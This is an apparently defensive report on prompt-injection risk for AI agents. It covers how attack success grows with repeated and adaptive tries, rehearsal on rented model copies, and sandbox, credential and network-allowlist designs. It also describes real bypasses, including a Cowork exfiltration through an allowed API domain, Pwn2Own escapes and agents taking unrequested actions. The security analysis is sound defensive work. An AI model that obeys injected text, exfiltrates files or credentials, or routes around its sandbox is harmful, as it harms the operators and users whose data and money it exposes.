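Differences between scenarios could also explain it. Suppose 93% of scenarios are immune and each try in the other 7% succeeds 1.43% of the time. The average success rate on one try is still 0.1%, but 100 tries produce at least one success in only 5.3% of scenarios, because most of the extra tries go to scenarios where nothing works. A firm whose assistant resembled one of the vulnerable scenarios would face a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the published 5–6%.

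Nobody knows how the same attacker would have done without feedback, so the gap doesn't show that adapting is useless. It also doesn't show that the risk levels off after 100 tries.

For earlier models, repeated tries raised the success rate less than independent tries would have, and the gap is too large to come from rounding. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks against Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, where the rate rose from 17.8% on one try to 78.6% by the 200th.

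At the other extreme, a small open model obeyed injected instructions up to half the time, depending on the wording. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to summarise text containing an instruction to make a harmless tool call. They tried six kinds of wording, with 24 samples of each. The most effective wording, which attributed the instruction to the document's owner, worked in half of its samples, while one that imitated an urgent system notice worked in 4%. With so few samples, the true rate for the best wording could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. From these results they calculated a 99.6% chance of at least one success within ten tries, or 93.6% if the attacker resends the same prompt. They did not test these estimates by running ten-try attacks.

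| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | Equal, independent tries would give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | 38% in 10, 99% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | about 0.1% | 5–6% in 100 | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, best wording | 50% | 99.6% in 10 (calculated) | 99.9% |
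| Qwen2.5-7B with a written warning, 13 tasks | 77% | 85% in 10 (calculated) | nearly 100% |

The last row comes from another experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, who had two Qwen models complete 13 tasks with tools, then calculated how often attacks would succeed within ten independent tries at each task. When the larger model's prompt included a warning, the most effective type of attack succeeded 77% of the time on one try and, by this calculation, 85% of the time within ten. If all the tasks were equally vulnerable, the ten-try figure would be nearly 100%. The whole gap comes from some tasks being easy to attack and others nearly immune. With only 13 tasks, the margins of error are wide, and the ten-try figure could be anywhere from 62% to 100%.

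Using one average attack success rate for all tasks overstates the risk from repeated tries, while estimating a separate rate for each task can understate it, as happened in Feng and colleagues' jailbreak tests. An operator testing an assistant should therefore record results for each task separately, but should not assume that a task with no successful attacks is immune.

### Newer models

Success rates against recent Claude models have fallen sharply in some settings. Anthropic publishes these rates in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. *Section 8*, from a set of online notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time when that model was operating a computer, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. In web browsing, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in one of 148 environments (0.7%), compared with 80% for Opus 4.6.

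Digital Applied (2026) cites an attack success rate of 0.41% from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are for coding tasks in which an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. According to the card, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with looser safeguards, also achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark.

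Trends are hard to read from such numbers. VentureBeat gives Opus 4.6 a rate of 0% over 200 coding attempts, so the later Opus 4.8, at 2.09%, looks worse. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to fool, the attackers may have improved, or the scenarios may have changed. In any of these cases, the 0% was a poor forecast of the later rate. Scores on the Gray Swan benchmark are also hard to compare over time. *Gray Swan*, another page of the same notes, says that the company and Anthropic corrected errors in the benchmark's grading, so some of the apparent progress between older and newer scores could come from that correction.

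An operator also needs to check whether a reported success rate is per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41% were the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the rate per attempt would be around 0.002%. The firm's cap would differ by a factor of 200 between the two readings.

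Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and the model's November 2026 system card again has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the list of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An operator should look up the card for the exact model it uses and find the test closest to its application. For the firm, a test of an assistant that reads email and calls tools would be more relevant than a test of one that writes code.

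Rates also vary between developers. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that 20.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of fixed but strong injections across 12 kinds of work. They quote 8.1% for Opus 4.6, but the two models ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the difference. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in the competition, 16% succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

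A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. Across the models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between robustness and scores on a difficult science test, which could easily have been due to chance. In Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment with tools, the larger Qwen model did what the attacker wanted in 86% of undefended runs and the smaller one in 66%. The larger model was much better at its ordinary tasks, completing 99% of them compared with the smaller model's 50%, so it may have been better at carrying out instructions, including the attacker's.

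### Attackers who learn from failure

Many benchmarks use a fixed set of hostile texts, which developers can run cheaply on every new model. But a real attacker whose email fails can write a different one.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated services such as email and banking. They compared three versions of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The first had no special training against injection. The second was trained with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The third was trained with their own method, SecPO, which uses much stronger attacks in training. They tested each version with a fixed attack on 949 cases, then with an automated search on 80 cases. In the search, another AI model wrote candidate texts and kept revising the most promising ones, for up to 800 tries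 per case.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attack | At least one success in 800 adaptive tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special training | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign seems to solve most of the problem when tested on the fixed attack, but it barely improves on the model with no special training when tested against the search. SecPO does much better, but its results also show that zero successes on a fixed attack can be weak evidence of how a model will hold up against a search. The fixed attack had no successes in 949 cases, which would normally suggest a rate below about 0.3%, yet the search found a working text in 7 of the 80 cases.

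Attackers often need far fewer than 800 tries. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that injects a text, checks whether the attack succeeded, partly succeeded, was detected or was ignored, and uses a language model to rewrite the text based on the result. On the InjectAgent benchmark, the standard texts succeeded 0% to 4% of the time against four recent models, while IterInject succeeded 33% to 90% of the time.

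The gains were smaller on AgentDojo, where the standard texts already worked more often. The success rate rose from 32.9% to 47.8% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 11.6% to 17.5% against GLM-5.1. Attacks succeeded most often on banking tasks, averaging 54% across the four models, compared with 11% for office tasks. IterInject's developers think this is because the attacker's aim there looks more like an ordinary request. This should worry the small firm, since its assistant normally receives requests to pay invoices.

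A test against Qwen3.5-27B measured the effects of feedback and a good starting text, separately and together. In attacks meant to cause direct harm, plain instructions never worked. Rewriting them in response to feedback raised the success rate to 18%, starting from a proven disguise raised it to 24%, and combining the two raised it to 67%, with an average of 2.5 rewrites per target. In a smaller trial on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the attack tool fully achieved 5 of 9 goals, but the agent was running on MiniMax-M2.1 instead of a Claude model, so the result is weak evidence about Claude models.

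The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) also found that jailbreaks of frontier models can succeed quickly. Fixed templates worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the successful attacks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal. These successes usually took only one or two rewrites.

These experiments give the attacker better feedback than the firm's assistant would. With IterInject, the attacker can see which tools the agent calls, whereas someone emailing the firm sees only a reply, a payment or silence. Under a cap of 50 emails a day, 800 tries through the firm's mailbox would also take 16 days, and somebody might notice. But an attacker can avoid these problems by experimenting elsewhere.

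### Rehearsing on another copy

If attackers can rent the model the firm uses, they can build an imitation of its assistant, give it a pretend bank account and watch every tool call. Their failed attempts would never reach the firm, so an input cap or a block on suspicious senders would not slow this testing. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need around 1,000 private tries on average to find a text that works, unless the firm's task is one of the nearly immune ones.

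Chen and colleagues' SecPO experiments show that practice can sometimes replace live tries. In addition to the search, they used PISmith, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. With their settings, the attacking model had about 15,000 practice attempts on 100 examples and then ten tries at each new case. On a test of instruction-following without tools, it succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign model in 94.0% of cases, while the search needed up to 800 tries per case to reach 93.7%. Against the SecPO model, however, PISmith succeeded in only 1.8% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the longer search.

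An attacker may be able to develop an attack without access to the target model. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) developed 40 successful jailbreaks on gpt-oss:120B, an open model, and replayed them word for word on commercial models. The jailbreaks worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A jailbreak comes from the user rather than from a document the model reads, so the rates for injections could be different.

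Injections from the competition that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled injections that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Opus 4.5. An injection that works on the strongest model is therefore likely to work on many others, but practising on a weak model seems to be poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

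This finding rests on only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, so each percentage could be off by about 15 points. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that participants could adapt a successful approach from one model to another, which may make attacks appear to transfer more easily.

Some attack texts worked in new situations with hardly any changes. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all presenting the task as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Successful methods can also be reused after the competition ends. IterInject takes its initial disguises from the strategies that Dziemian and colleagues catalogued, so its users start with what hundreds of earlier attackers learned.

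How often an attack works a second time may matter most to the firm. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A 50% success rate is lower than that of the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise, but a hundred times the 0.5% average for Opus 4.5. At that rate, the 48 emails from the earlier example would cost the firm about $48,000 instead of $480.

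Attacks would probably succeed less often against the firm's real assistant than against an imitation, but the firm should still plan for two kinds of attacker. The success rate from a recent benchmark is a reasonable starting point for strangers who send standard texts to thousands of companies, while 50% is more realistic for someone who has rehearsed an attack on the same model. Each of that person's emails would cost the firm $1,000 on average, twice what it is willing to lose in a day.

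## Sandboxes: confining the files, programs and credentials a model can reach

No daily cap on emails can keep the firm within its tolerated loss against an attacker who has rehearsed, unless the firm also reduces *D*. A lower payment limit would help, but an attacker may be able to reach more than payments. Suppose the firm lets its assistant run programs to unpack attachments and add up spreadsheet figures. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run command-line tools with all the permissions of the person using them. If the firm's assistant does the same, one hostile attachment could lead it to read saved passwords, alter the accounts or install software that keeps running after someone deletes the email.

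Checking each command before it runs isn't enough to confine a model, because a command can start other programs. NVIDIA notes that an application can't monitor or control what another process does after handing over to it, and that attackers often reach a restricted tool through a permitted one. The operating system works at a lower level, so the limits it enforces apply to the command and every program it starts.

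### One command from start to finish

Claude Code has a sandbox of this kind for shell commands, the text instructions that start programs. Suppose the firm's assistant used it on a Linux computer to run a script that adds up the invoices in a folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, this is roughly what would happen:

1. Claude Code, which itself runs outside the sandbox, starts the script using bubblewrap, a Linux tool that gives a program a restricted view of the computer. Anything the script starts gets the same restricted view, and none of it has a direct route to the network.
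2. The script reads the invoices and saves the total in the same folder. By default it can read almost every file on the computer, but it can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added.
3. Each time the script opens or changes a file, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. The computer's own kernel handles the call and applies the sandbox's restrictions.
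4. Suppose hostile text in an invoice has led the model to add a line that edits a start-up file in the user's home folder, so that the attacker's code would run at the next login. The kernel refuses the change, and the script receives an error.
5. When the script finishes, its process ends and the sandbox deletes the placeholder files it used to enforce some of the restrictions. The total stays in the working folder, along with anything else the script wrote there.

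The refusal in step 4 may not be final. Some harmless programs fail inside the sandbox, so the model can ask to rerun a failed command outside it. Depending on the settings, a person or a second model reviews the request, an existing permission rule approves it, or the command runs without approval. Administrators can turn these retries off.

The sandbox also blocks changes to certain files inside the working folder, including the files Claude Code loads its settings and extensions from. A command that edited those files could gain more access the next time Claude Code started.

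Anything the script leaves behind in step 5 can cause trouble later. NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes collect old credentials, confidential files and code that a later attacker could use. It recommends creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the existing one on a schedule, such as weekly.

An operator should also check how much of the agent the sandbox covers. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, while local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) have the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox. To put everything behind one boundary, the operator has to run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

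### From a shared kernel to a separate machine

Isolation methods differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer the sandbox runs on. The hypervisor in the table is the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines.

| Method | Shared with the host | What a failure exposes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | the kernel, and a restricted view of the same files | the user's files, or the whole computer if the flaw is in the kernel | very little speed; some programs don't work |
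| Container (Docker) | the kernel | the host and its other containers | little speed; more set-up |
| Container with gVisor | the kernel, but only through gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's | moderate to large slowdown |
| WebAssembly | the browser or application that runs it | that browser or application | little speed; some software is missing |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | the hardware and hypervisor | the hypervisor, then the host and other machines on it | a short start-up delay; more engineering |
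| Full virtual machine | the hardware and hypervisor | the hypervisor, then the host and other machines on it | a full start-up; more memory |

A process sandbox is the easiest to adopt because it uses features already in the operating system. It has some limitations. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, Docker doesn't work, most database programs can't connect to their servers, and native Windows isn't supported. A more serious weakness is that sandboxed code shares the host's kernel. Agents run whatever code the model writes, so an attacker who controls the model can target a kernel flaw directly and may take over the whole computer.

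A container gives a program its own set of files and list of running processes, but system calls still go to the host's kernel. Anthropic says a container's strength depends on how it is set up. Leaky Vessels, a since-patched flaw in the widely used container software runc, allowed a specially made container to reach the host's files. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites it as an example of the weaknesses that agent sandboxes inherit from the software beneath them.

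gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. The script's system calls go to gVisor, which handles them itself and makes far fewer requests to the real kernel. NVIDIA prefers this to sharing the kernel outright but considers it potentially weaker than full virtualisation. It doesn't seem to require specially written agents. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three existing agents, including the popular open-source assistant OpenClaw, in separate gVisor sandboxes, with further sandboxes for the models and the chat server that connected them.

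WebAssembly is harder to rank because it usually confines one program rather than a whole working environment. It is a format for compiled programs that run on a simulated processor and can access only the functions that the surrounding application provides. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes a web service in which a model writes Python code to draw charts. The service runs this code in the user's browser, using a WebAssembly version of Python, rather than on its own server. Malicious code then reaches only the browser sandbox of the person who asked for the chart and doesn't affect other users. This also saves the service computing power. But code that needs a package unavailable in the browser will fail, so this method suits charts better than general office work.

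A virtual machine has its own kernel. The University of Cambridge's guidance on Docker's small virtual machines explains that code escaping from a virtual machine must first defeat isolation enforced by the hardware, whereas code escaping from a container must get past restrictions applied by the host's kernel, which attackers have done through kernel flaws. Small virtual machines start quickly because they omit most of what a normal computer needs. The guide *Agent Sandboxing* says that Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud services, starts in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory per machine.

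Anthropic rates the overhead of virtual machines as high, while NVIDIA says it is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Both can be right, because an eighth of a second is slow for starting a program but hardly noticeable before a model response that takes several seconds. Operators can also postpone deciding whether to use virtual machines. Kubernetes' *Build Agents in a Safer Environment* describes a common interface for agent sandboxes that lets operators switch between gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine.

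### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has used three of these methods in its own products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and it has no access to the user's computer. A successful attack can therefore do little, but Claude also can't work on the files on that computer. The sandbox is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's servers, and customers from one another.

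Claude Code works on the user's own computer. At first it could read files freely but needed permission to change them, run commands or use the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the permission prompts. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, which lets Claude run commands without asking as long as they stay inside the boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced prompts by 84% in internal use.

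The 84% figure measures convenience. Users who see fewer permission prompts may read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they do, or how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Any gain in safety comes from the sandbox's boundary, which an operator can weaken by allowing too much through it.

The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office workers, most of whom can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore put it in a full virtual machine, whose boundary doesn't rely on the user's judgement. On the user's computer, the machine can access only a folder chosen by the user and Claude's own settings folder. The user's folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

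Cowork's entire agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside had the authority to let a command run without that confinement. Claude Code does have such a program, and hostile text or a tired user can get it to run a command without the sandbox. But whenever Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside, where it can still talk to the user and help fix the fault, and left code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of any code the agent runs. However, local tool servers also moved outside and now run like any other software the user installs.

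Isolation made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies install security software that checks each computer for suspicious processes, but this software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what runs inside it. Anthropic offers logs that administrators can collect afterwards, and acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. The earlier formula for the loss from an attack that continues until somebody stops it was *R* × *T* × *p* × *D*. A virtual machine lowers *D*, the damage per success, but may lengthen *T*, the time to detection. If *T* tripled, the virtual machine would have to cut *D* by more than two-thirds to reduce the total loss.

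A temporary container would probably work best for the firm's invoice script. The script needs only the invoices and returns a number, so it doesn't need access to an employee's computer. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says isolation matters most when an agent runs unattended or with few prompts, and both would be true of an assistant that handles 100 emails a day.

### Keeping credentials outside

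A credential, such as a password or an access token, lets its holder control something outside the sandbox. If the firm's assistant has the bank password, an attacker can have it log in to the bank directly, without escaping the sandbox, and bypass the software that limits payments to $2,000 per email. *D* then rises to the full $100,000 in the account, and at *p* = 0.5% the expected-loss cap falls from 50 emails a day to 1.

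Replacing the process sandbox with a virtual machine wouldn't change that figure, because the password would still be inside. Moving the password to a separate payment service would change it, because the service would apply the $2,000 limit to the assistant's payment requests before logging in to the bank. The strength of the sandbox would still matter, since code that escaped might find the password elsewhere on the same computer, but an attacker would need a flaw in the sandbox as well as a successful email.

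In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude nearly always sent out an employee's cloud credentials. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could have reliably stopped it. Yet commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read credential files by default, and users have to list the ones they want to protect. Users who switch on the sandbox without doing this are relying on the network rules to keep those credentials from being sent out.

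To protect a listed credential, Anthropic's sandbox can either hide it completely or show commands a meaningless placeholder. If a command sends the placeholder in a request to an approved server, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential. The command can therefore use the credential without holding it.

On macOS, the placeholder method works for credentials stored in environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start, but not for credentials stored in files. The sandbox blocks access to those files instead. Users can also hide only the secret part of a file by describing what the secret looks like, but on Linux, if nothing matches the description, commands can read the real file by default.

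A placeholder also doesn't stop an attacker from using the credential through the agent while the session lasts. Claude Code's web version addresses this for git, which programmers use to store and share code. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy adds the real credential only after checking the request, including whether the agent is sending code to the permitted branch of the project. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a temporary token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

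NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the current task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens. The firm's invoice script would get no credentials.

### How well the boundaries have held

Anthropic says that the established isolation software in its products, including gVisor and the hypervisors, has been dependable, and that the failures occurred in software it wrote around them. Three of the flaws reported to it between mid-2025 and January 2026 allowed code in a project to run before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, the project's settings file defined a hook containing the attacker's command. If a developer downloaded the project to review it and started Claude Code there, Claude Code read the settings and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

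A stronger sandbox around shell commands wouldn't have helped, because hooks run outside it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the tool wait for the user's consent before reading the project's settings. Rashidi confirmed two such flaws, both patched, in the US national vulnerability database, with severity scores of 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10. The first let project code run before consent, and the second could leak the user's data, including their Anthropic account keys.

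Outside experts also found ways through. Pwn2Own, a contest that pays security researchers to attack current software, included a category for coding agents at its Berlin event in May 2026. An attack had to begin with something an outsider could control, such as a web page or a code repository, and had to work during ordinary use. Jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary didn't count, and neither did attacks that needed the agent's unsafe modes. The daily results from Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, add up as follows:

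| Target | Entries | New flaw | Already known flaw | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 attacks worked on stage, and skilled researchers were able to break every coding agent they targeted. The 91% success rate can't be applied to a typical attack, because the organisers chose among the applicants and contestants had time to prepare and to withdraw. Contestants showed no new flaws in Anthropic's products, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the known flaws still worked on the day.

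Trend Micro, which runs the contest, traces the flaws to two causes in *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Agents depend on ordinary developer tools that can do far more than the task requires, and they ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. Trend Micro was withholding details of the flaws until the vendors had time to fix them, so the results can't show which isolation methods failed. The Zero Day Initiative says the organisers have kept the category for the next contest, in Ireland.

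Stronger forms of isolation failed at the same event. One researcher won $50,000 for using a single bug to exploit NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. Childs also reports a $200,000 prize for an attack on VMware ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, that ran code across the boundary between customers. The first new attack on Codex earned $40,000. The organisers reserved the largest prizes for flaws with the greatest impact, so these amounts are only a loose guide to difficulty.

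Researchers have also tested AI models as the attackers, and found that capable models could discover and exploit weaknesses deliberately placed in containers.

Operators can't derive a failure rate from any of this. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments, 31 of them from 2025 and 2026, and sorted them into 17 categories. Five papers proposed isolation systems and six proposed permission systems, but none compared the two kinds on the same attacks. The developers generally tested their systems against attacks they had designed themselves. The ratings in Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods, such as "good" and "excellent", are therefore expert opinion, and an operator can't use them to calculate how much switching methods would reduce *D* or the chance of an escape.

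### The cost of separation, and undoing damage

IsolateGPT, one of the research systems in Rashidi's review, separates an agent's third-party components as a phone separates apps, so that they can interact only through defined interfaces that require permission. Its developers found that this protected against a compromised component and against data theft, and added less than 30% to the running time of most queries they tested.

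Other systems try to make harmful actions reversible, since some will get through. DeltaBox saves snapshots of the sandbox and can restore them later. Each snapshot stores only what has changed since the previous one, so saving or restoring takes a few milliseconds. That should be fast enough to take a snapshot before every tool call.

Another design treats an agent's actions as a transaction, a group of changes that the system can complete or roll back as a whole. In its developer's tests, it intercepted every high-risk command, and every rollback succeeded. Rashidi's complaint about developers who choose their own attacks is a reason to treat these perfect scores with caution.

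The YoloFS file system puts an agent's changes in a holding area and keeps snapshots, so that mistakes are easier to see and correct. Its developers examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

Rollback reduces *D* only for damage that stays inside the sandbox. If an attacker got the assistant to overwrite the firm's accounts, the firm could restore them from a snapshot within seconds of noticing. Restoring the snapshot wouldn't reverse a $2,000 payment or retrieve a contract that the assistant had emailed to a stranger.

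### Misuse of what is already inside

A sandbox has to contain whatever the agent needs for its work, and it can't protect those contents from the agent. A hijacked Claude Cowork could still damage files in the folder the user chose. The firm's assistant has to read customers' emails and send replies, so an attacker could misuse both abilities without opening a forbidden file.

Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, then to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, which the agent publishes with the rest of the project. Adam and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 make this mistake, although nobody had attacked it and the user had requested each step. A sandbox with no network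 access would have prevented the leak, but also the publishing, and they expect users to disable such restrictions quickly.

They propose putting a small sandbox around each risky operation within a tool, with rules that can change from one call to the next. Before the agent uses the tool, a program analyses its code, lists what the tool can do to files and the network, and checks that the small sandboxes are in place. They tried a prototype on one real tool server. The approach depends on someone writing the right rule for each call, which they assume has been done. Rashidi found the same assumption throughout the research on enforcement, and found no study of what happens when the rules are wrong.

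Separate sandboxes for each tool leave another gap, because the model reads every tool's output. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. Three of the four had partial sandboxing, and the fourth, NemoClaw, ran the whole agent in a sandbox. But all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, so hostile text returned by one tool could influence the model's next tool call. Even if the firm's mail reader and payment tool ran in separate virtual machines, an email could still cause the model, which uses both, to make a payment. Pirch and colleagues think agents could give each tool call its own limited context, but they found no attempt to do so in these four.

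Agents sometimes exceed their instructions even without hostile text. One experiment covered by Rashidi measured how often coding agents completed a harmless task but also took actions nobody had requested. The rate for Claude Code was 0% when a sentence in the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and 17.1% without that sentence. A sandbox would allow these actions as long as they involved only files and tools the agent could already use.

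For the firm, a sandbox could keep a malicious attachment away from saved passwords and the rest of the computer, and a separate payment service could keep the bank password out of reach. An attacker could still send a convincing invoice for $1,900, and the assistant would pay it. The sandbox wouldn't block the payment, because the assistant would be using the tool the firm had provided and staying within the $2,000 limit.

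## Network limits: where an agent may connect and what it may send

The sandbox around the firm's invoice script limits which files the script can open. If the script can reach the internet, it can send any of those files to anyone. In two of the security failures Anthropic learned the most from, data left in this way, by a route that the rules allowed.

### Refusing every connection that isn't on a list

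The invoice script needs no network, so the firm can simply cut it off. A program that does need some connections can have an allowlist of domains, the names that identify sites and services on the internet. Claude Code's sandbox refuses all connections by default, and commands reach approved domains through a proxy outside it. With a proxy of this kind, a connection goes roughly as follows:

1. A program in the sandbox asks to connect to a domain, such as the firm's accounting service. It has no direct route out, so the request goes to the proxy.
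2. The proxy compares the domain with the allowlist. If the domain isn't there, the proxy refuses the connection or asks a person.
3. If the domain is on the list, the proxy looks up its numerical address, opens the connection and relays data in both directions.

The proxy should do the lookup itself because a lookup can also carry data. A program allowed to look up any name could look up one containing a password, such as "hunter2.attacker.example". The attacker's server answers lookups for that domain, so it would receive the password even if the program never opened a page.

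Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can detect which domain a program is contacting but can't read the request. To check the request, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which takes more work to set up.

Where the rules are enforced also matters. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a secured version of the OpenClaw assistant, applies its network allowlist in the operating system's kernel. A separate process decides what to permit, so a hijacked agent can't override the decision.

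A denylist blocks fewer legitimate connections than an allowlist, but its author has to anticipate every bad destination. Before each fetch, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages sends the site's name to Anthropic, which checks it against a denylist. Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, found that the tool rejected requests for Reddit, the BBC and The Economist before contacting those sites, and that Anthropic doesn't publish its criteria. A denylist can keep an agent away from known sites, but an attacker can register a new, unlisted domain for a few dollars.

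Denylists for shell commands have the same weakness. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists, collected from GitHub, which used a language model to propose bypasses for each list and a sandbox to test them. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

### Every page an agent opens is another input

A connection also brings in text, which may be malicious. An allowlist of reputable sites doesn't prevent this, because strangers write much of the text on those sites. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check but still loads a README containing an attacker's instructions.

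The firm set its cap of 50 emails a day by assuming one hostile text per email. If the assistant also opens three links in each email, and the attacker wrote all three pages, each email gives the attacker four tries. At *p* = 0.5%, the chance that at least one works is about 2%, so 50 emails would cost the firm nearly $2,000 on average instead of $500. To stay within $500, the firm would have to lower the cap to 12 emails or stop the assistant from opening links.

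In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect the results before the model reads them. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do the inspection, though it adds delay and will miss some attacks.

Another risk is that a tool running on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the operator has approved it. With a locally installed tool, the operator can read the code and pin the version. Anthropic reviews the tools in its own directory and advises people to try any others on fake data first.

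### The right address and the wrong account

Claude Cowork has to call Anthropic's models, so its allowlist included api.anthropic.com. A third party then reported a way to steal files through that address.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential that identifies which Anthropic customer's account a request belongs to. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, so the files reached the attacker's Anthropic account even though the virtual machine had worked as designed.

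Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy accepts only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could get Anthropic's servers to fetch something on the program's behalf.

The check had to be inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks to Anthropic's servers like one from any other customer. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable a proxy inside it, whereas it would have to escape first to interfere with one outside.

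Anthropic, which had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function reachable at that domain. Before adding a domain, an operator should therefore ask what an attacker with their own account could do there. If the site lets people upload files, publish projects or send messages, the attacker can use it to receive stolen data.

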